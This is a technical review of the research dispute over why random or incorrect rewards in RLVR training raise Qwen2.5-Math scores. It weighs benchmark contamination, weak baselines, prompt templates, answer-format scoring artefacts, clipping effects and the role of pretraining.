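The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, its results improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of sixteen attempts. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer, made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, quickly wrecked the model's performance.

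Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also learned from correct rewards, but never beat its own best of sixteen. Spurious rewards pushed it below where it had started.

### Does the arithmetic result prove memorisation?

The Fudan group reasons that if Qwen's mathematical strength explained the gains from random rewards, those rewards should also work on new mathematics. Since they didn't, the group rules out strength and concludes that contamination is the cause. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new.

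A competition problem can usually be solved in several ways, and much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from switching to the approach it was better at, often code reasoning. A long calculation offers much less choice, and writing a Python program doesn't help a model that can't run it and still has to predict all the decimals. If random rewards only strengthen existing behaviours, they could fail on these calculations because Qwen has none that would help.

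The graded reward is a second difference between the two tests. On RandomCalculation, the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer was, whereas on MATH-500 it depended only on whether the answer was right. The random reward was a coin flip in both cases. So both the questions and the comparison between correct and random rewards changed. The researchers also measured progress by the graded reward, which can rise as answers get closer even if none is exactly right.

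They do offer a reason why memory would matter, which is that clipping favours tokens the model already gives a very high probability. In a sample of 100 questions from each test, Qwen gave consistently high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers and much more scattered ones to those in its ten-step calculations. They attribute the high probabilities to memory, but a model can also give high probabilities because a problem is easy, and the ninth decimal place of a long calculation is hard to predict.

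A further comparison has a similar weakness. After Qwen was trained with random rewards, its MATH-500 answers overlapped with its earlier answers by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap for ten-step calculations was 0.25. The Fudan group takes the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of retrieval. But training with correct rewards gave 0.56 on MATH-500, so the overlap depends much more on the kind of question than on the kind of reward.

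New competition problems marked right or wrong would make a better test. AIME 2025 comes closest. Random rewards had only a weak effect there, which is consistent with memorisation but also with the explanation in *Spurious Rewards* that the new questions were less like Qwen's pretraining text. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

The explanations may be compatible. A web page that gives a MATH question with a Python solution would teach a model both the question and the habit of answering such questions in code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of reward errors in RLVR, still lists the cause of the random-reward gains among the field's open disagreements.

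### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which came out in January 2026 and appeared at ICML that year, Yan, Li and colleagues tried to find the memorised answers inside the model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. They treated test questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and those it got right both times as stable.

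The researchers' first clue was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full question and answer. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. They take this as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from question to stored answer.

Yan and colleagues then looked for where the shortcut was located in the model. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, where many researchers think models store facts. They copied the internal activity of the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked how many correct answers this restored. Copying from the MLPs restored more than copying from attention. It worked well up to layer 20 but much less well at layer 21.

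They also translated the activity at each layer into the token it favoured. On a question whose answer was 4, a successful attempt showed an early signal at layer 19 and a strong push towards "4" at layer 23. In a failed attempt, the later layers still pushed towards "4", but the early signal was weaker and the model answered 3. From results like these, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that the layers from 21 on adapt to it.

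To test this, they put the original MLP weights back into parts of the trained model. The table shows the resulting accuracy on leaked questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Accuracy on the stable questions hardly changed. Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed more than half of the training gain on MATH-500 and somewhat less than half of the gain on MinervaMath. This is good evidence that these layers matter for the improvement.

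It is less clear that the improvement consists of memorised answers. In this experiment, the untrained model got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right, although the researchers had chosen those questions because the model got them wrong. The sorting may have depended heavily on the prompt or on chance. Every improvement on these tests also counts as a leak by this sorting, whatever caused it. This is a particular problem for MinervaMath, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of that test's truncated questions in the Fudan experiment.

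In another intervention, Yan and colleagues turned the activity of selected neurons in layer 18 up or down. Accuracy on the contaminated tests rose by 4.4 points or fell by 3.8, with no consistent effect on questions the model hadn't seen.

They then built a selective version, in which a detector checks the activity at layer 19 and, if it finds signs of a leaked question, the system halves the activity of 50 neurons there. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of those wrong again. The detector flagged nothing in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so those scores stayed the same.

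Those 19 questions are the most direct evidence in the paper that particular gains depend on this part of the network. The other 60 flagged answers survived, either because they didn't depend on it or because the model could reach them another way. The system left the 49 unflagged questions alone, so their answers couldn't change. The lack of flags on newer tests is harder to interpret, because the researchers had trained their detectors to separate leaked questions from stable ones, and such a detector might partly be recognising the style of MATH questions.

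### Qwen3

The problem persists in Qwen3. The Fudan group gave the Qwen3 base models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the 4B, 8B and 14B models completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the questions exactly. For AIME 2024, the figures were 16.7%, 23.3% and 33.3%. None of the three models exactly completed any question from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

Qwen3 models given further training after pretraining completed far fewer questions than their base models. Qwen3-8B completed 5.8% of MATH-500, against 32.0% for its base model. The further training probably changed how the model continues a fragment more than it erased what the model had memorised, so a low score on this test can't show that a model's pretraining data was clean.

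Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which started with high scores and gained a lot from incorrect rewards. In their main text, they describe the same contamination pattern as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they are more cautious in their appendices. Training improved Qwen3-8B's ability to complete truncated questions less than it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and copying its activity layer by layer gave results more like those for Llama and OLMo. Other measurements resembled Qwen2.5's, including a peak in one measure of MLP change, though at layer 33. Together with the Fudan results, these findings make it likely that Qwen3 had seen the older tests, but they don't establish how much its gains from spurious rewards depend on that exposure.

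### How the Qwen team filtered its data

The Qwen team did try to keep test questions out of the training data. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the team looked for the longest sequence of tokens that a piece of training text shared with a test question, in the same order but allowing gaps. It removed the training text if this sequence had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts.

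For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues describe a similar filter that checks for a run of 13 matching tokens as well as the 60% overlap. They also found that many questions in MATH's training set closely resemble its test questions, and they removed these near-copies too. For example, one training question asks for the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and the test version divides by 9. Near-copies could help a model guess roughly how a truncated question continues, but the model also has to get the numbers right to match it exactly.

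These filters should catch a web page that reproduces a MATH question of 13 or more tokens word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's ability to complete half of MATH-500 suggests that many copies got through anyway, perhaps because of differences in formatting. The AMC and AIME results may have a simpler explanation, which is that those tests were never filtered out of the pretraining data. Yang and colleagues name MATH and the school-level test GSM8K as examples of tests they filtered out of that data, but mention AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 only in discussing later training stages, which the base models never went through.

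The team had checked the previous generation for leakage. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) found that 31.7% of MATH test questions still shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data, but attributed most of these matches to common expressions. When the matching questions were removed, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score rose from 52.9% to 57.6%. It would probably have fallen if the model had been relying on leaked answers. This is some evidence against memorisation, but it isn't conclusive, because longer questions are more likely to contain a match and may also be harder. Removing them could raise the score even if some had leaked.

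Neither *Reasoning or Memorization?* nor *Spurious Rewards Paradox* cites a public reply from Lin or the Qwen team to the criticism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* has eight authors, two of whom list Alibaba Group as their affiliation, but the paper was not written on behalf of the Qwen team.

None of this shows that the Qwen team deliberately trained on the tests. The team collected mathematical text from the web and used Qwen models to extract and refine the questions and answers in it. Public copies of MATH could easily end up in such a collection by accident. The Fudan group itself blames large-scale web crawling and notes that such copies are notoriously difficult to remove. An accidental leak undermines a researcher's MATH-500 score as much as a deliberate one, but an accusation of cheating would need evidence of how the team chose its data. Testing the model with truncated questions can't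 provide that evidence, because the results would be the same in both cases.

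## Other explanations: weak baselines, prompts and model strength

If Qwen2.5 had memorised the tests, its final scores were too high, but its gains could also be misleading because its starting scores were too low. If researchers' initial evaluation understates what a model can do, almost any further training will seem to help, even training with random rewards.

### Starting scores that were too low

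Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this argument in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), an online audit of seven widely shared papers. Two were *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on training with one example. Three were about rewarding a model for being confident in its own answers: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. The other two were *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers*.

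The auditors compared each paper's starting score with figures from Qwen's own releases or from a standardised evaluation. They found that most papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and that in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when measured properly. They suspected ordinary causes, such as poor sampling settings, limits on answer length, and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

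Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) published the standardised scores in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, which Prabhu co-wrote. They measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500, close to the 63.6% that *SimpleRL-Zoo* had reported. Shao and colleagues had started from 49.4%, and the table shows how much of their reported gains would remain with the higher starting score.

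| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column probably overcorrects. The auditors compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models, and a better evaluation might have raised those models' scores too. Measuring the gain properly requires testing the models the same way before and after training.

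Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for several models trained with ordinary RLVR. Three methods that started from Qwen2.5 base models (Oat-Zero, LIMR and SimpleRL-Zoo) still produced statistically significant gains, especially on MATH-500. The gains were often about as large as those from Alibaba's own instruction training, but the improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. The audit casts doubt on the size of many published gains, but RLVR with correct rewards does improve these models.

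The one-example paper has a similar problem. It reported that training on a single question raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. But the forced Python opening in *Spurious Rewards* got the same model to 60.4% with no training. From that score, the gain is about 13 points instead of nearly 38. Wang notes in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* that the model in the one-example paper also gained 27.4 points from a term that only encourages varied output, with no reward for correct answers.

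The figures for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B disagree even more. One study of noisy rewards, covered in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, reports 4.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained model. *Mirage or Method?* lists 40.8%, and the Fudan group measured 67.6%. Depending on the baseline, a method that brought this model to 60% could be reported as a gain of 55.2 percentage points or a loss of 7.6.

### Prompts and chat templates

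Much of this disagreement comes from the text placed around the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Fudan researchers tested models on MATH-500 with and without their official chat templates:

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

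The template barely affects Qwen's instruct model, which Alibaba trained on text in that format. The researchers reason that the base models had never learned to use a template, so they start RLVR at a disadvantage and recover as they adapt to it. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it up to the 72.2% it already scored without a template. Shao and colleagues got 70.8% from random rewards, slightly below that score.

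This weakens the case that spurious rewards improved Qwen's reasoning, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. When the last 40% of each MATH-500 question was missing, the template also cut the model's accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%. Without a template, the model seems to treat a question as a document to continue, which would make it easier to recall text it has seen. But removing the template also raised the MinervaMath score from 9.2% to 14.7%, even though Qwen could complete almost none of that test's truncated questions. So the template probably suppresses some real skill as well as recall.

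In June 2025, the Spurious Rewards team reported that putting lorem ipsum placeholder text around each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. This was nearly as large as the gain from training with random rewards. The placeholder text also gave higher scores than the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *A Sober Look*. Hochlehnert and colleagues couldn't reproduce the full gain, but they saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5 models, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct the placeholder text worked better than their own mathematics prompt.

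Filler text can't teach a model mathematics, so the default prompt must have kept the model from solving problems it was already capable of solving, whether by reasoning or from memory. That makes the gains from random rewards less impressive, but it doesn't explain how random updates improve a model.

### Answer format outside mathematics

Researchers often train a model on mathematics, test it on other subjects, and take an improvement as a sign that it has learned to reason more generally. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that most of this improvement can come from a change in where the model writes its answer.

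In one example, the task is to find the average speed of a runner who covers 100 metres. Before RLVR training, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with RLVR gives the same answer but puts the B in an answer box, as it learned to do in its mathematics training. A scoring program that checks only the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

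Lyu scored the outputs of four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained with RLVR, in two ways. The first used programs copied from public code, and the second used Lyu's own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. Over the whole set, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. Because Lyu had written the second program, two language models also read a sample of the answers without seeing the answer key, and a third settled their disagreements. By their reading, the share was 77%.

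One of the four pairs started from a Mistral model, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. It also depends on how a model was trained. In a 32B pair made with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model already put its answers in the box when asked. Lyu's results aren't corrections to published scores, because Lyu generated new answers with new prompts and applied some of the scoring programs to tests that the programs' developers hadn't used them for.

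Lyu's result weakens the claim that RLVR on mathematics makes 7B models better at other subjects, but it doesn't explain the MATH-500 gains. On MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, both the base and trained models boxed 96–97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so the choice of program hardly mattered.

### Is clipping strong enough to matter?

With better measurement, the gain from random rewards shrinks but doesn't clearly disappear. Shao and colleagues attributed that gain to clipping, which they thought pushes a model towards what it was already likely to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) argues that this push is too weak to teach a model anything.

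The researchers divide GRPO's objective into the part that would exist without clipping and a correction that clipping adds. For example, a token that has become 25% more likely, in an answer with an advantage of +1, would contribute 1.25 to the objective without clipping. Clipping caps this at 1.20, so the correction is only −0.05. They prove an upper bound on the total correction from the upper clipping limit. This bound shrinks as the learning steps get smaller and as fewer tokens pass the limit. They conclude that the correction can't improve accuracy directly.

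The correction is small, but it could still add up over hundreds of steps if it pushes in a steady direction, because with random rewards the larger part averages out to zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some support for such a push in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good options. A standard reinforcement learning method behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that when the same team trained language models with random rewards, the models' reasoning did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

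In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, clipping matters because it lowers entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the possible outputs, and p is the probability of each. The entropy H is 0.69 if a model chooses evenly between two answers, and falls to 0.33 if it gives one of them 90%. An earlier approximation implied that random rewards would leave entropy unchanged, because they are unrelated to an answer's probability. When the researchers included clipping, which that approximation had left out, they found that entropy falls and the model becomes more confident.

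Confidence helps only if the model's most likely answers are good, and the researchers found that lowering entropy wasn't enough to improve accuracy. They therefore also point to the model's strength. Random rewards sometimes go to wrong answers and miss right ones, but a strong model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer are rewarded by mistake. This explains why a strong model can train on random rewards without getting worse, but not why it would improve.

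The researchers report gains from random rewards in Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ models with 7B to 32B parameters, which they take as evidence that the effect isn't confined to contaminated Qwen models. The Llama result supports this, but QwQ is Alibaba's own reasoning model, so its gains are weak evidence that the effect extends to other families. They also tested mainly on MATH-500, where the Qwen results could still reflect memorisation. Their results seriously challenge the clipping explanation but are compatible with the idea that random rewards strengthen useful habits such as code reasoning.

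### Being good at the task already

*Mirage or Method?* (August 2025) tests more directly whether the effect needs contamination. The researchers propose that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at the task. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, if a model gets two out of eight attempts right, four of those attempts picked at random have a 79% chance of including a right one.

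They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on logic puzzles. "Operation" in the table means KOR-Bench's made-up operations, which neither model family seems to have memorised. BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Start | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
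| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |

With random rewards, Llama gained 8.8 points on Operation, where it was already strong, and lost 5.7 on MATH-500, where it was weak. Qwen also gained on Operation but lost on BBH. So a model can gain from random rewards without being a Qwen model or having seen the test. This is the best evidence against the Fudan group's claim that contamination explains the whole effect, although it may still explain much of the effect on MATH-500.

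The results don't rule out weak baselines as an explanation. Qwen scored only 27.2% on Operation before training, yet the researchers class the task as one of its strengths because the model often succeeded within several attempts. A model that can solve a problem but often fails because of the prompt would show the same pattern. A weak baseline is less likely for Llama, which started at 60.4%. But Llama gained almost as much from format rewards as from random ones, so it may mostly have learned to format its answers properly.

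Tolerance of noisy rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe the strength of the signal in a noisy reward with a simple formula:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. Flipping 40% of rewards gives a J of 0.2, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning, so the formula must leave out something important about the starting model.

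### Making Llama more like Qwen

If Qwen's advantage comes from its pretraining, similar pretraining should give Llama the same advantage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, tested this.

Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B first received the same RLVR training with correct rewards. Qwen improved across a range of tests, and its correct answers gradually became longer. Llama improved little and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to write a boxed answer immediately, then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

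The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on different mixtures of text, with 20 billion tokens each time, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One high-quality collection of mathematical web pages helped a lot, while another hardly helped. Adding long worked solutions improved the results further but made training unstable. Short solutions helped only when the mixture also included 1% instruction-following text. The extra pretraining sometimes barely changed Llama's scores until after reinforcement learning, so a base model's test scores may not show how well it will respond to RLVR.

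For the final models, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They then made three branches with another 20 billion tokens, using short solutions, long solutions or both. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between Llama and Qwen, which differ in many ways, because the researchers changed the pretraining themselves. It suggests that Qwen responds well to RLVR largely because Alibaba had trained it on a lot of good mathematics, including questions with worked answers. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on over a trillion tokens of such material, several times the amount it took for Llama to match the general Qwen2.5 models.

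*OctoThinker* makes it hard to argue that Qwen's response to correct rewards depends on something special in its architecture. It provides less evidence about spurious rewards, because the researchers didn't use them. It also doesn't separate skill from memory, since any large collection of mathematical web pages may contain old test questions.

### What changed in research practice

After these disputes, more researchers began to treat the starting model and the test set-up as possible causes of a result. *Tricks or Traps?*, a review at ICLR 2026, attributes conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to differences in settings, training data and starting models. *Mirage or Method?*, also at ICLR 2026, compares two model families. Tu and colleagues found that several well-known gains shrink when the trained and untrained models get the same prompts, test versions and number of attempts.

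Random rewards have become a research tool as well as a control. In 2026, Mao and colleagues used them to study how OLMo-2's response to training changed as the model developed. OLMo suits this work because its training data is public. Researchers can search the data for test questions instead of inferring contamination from which questions the model can complete.

Newer tests are also more common. In 2026, Yan and colleagues used AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench to check their findings about memorised answers. But models pretrained after early 2025 may have seen AIME 2025, and some researchers generate new problems instead. Gupta and Joshi did this for arithmetic tasks, and report that a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the same word had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

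Chandak and colleagues had asked researchers to publish their trained models and the individual answers behind their scores. Lyu's study shows that with stored answers, anyone can check a reported gain on an ordinary computer without repeating the training. It also shows how much the field still depends on Qwen. Lyu looked for public models trained by RLVR directly from a known base model, and five of the seven chosen for the main study started from Qwen2.5.
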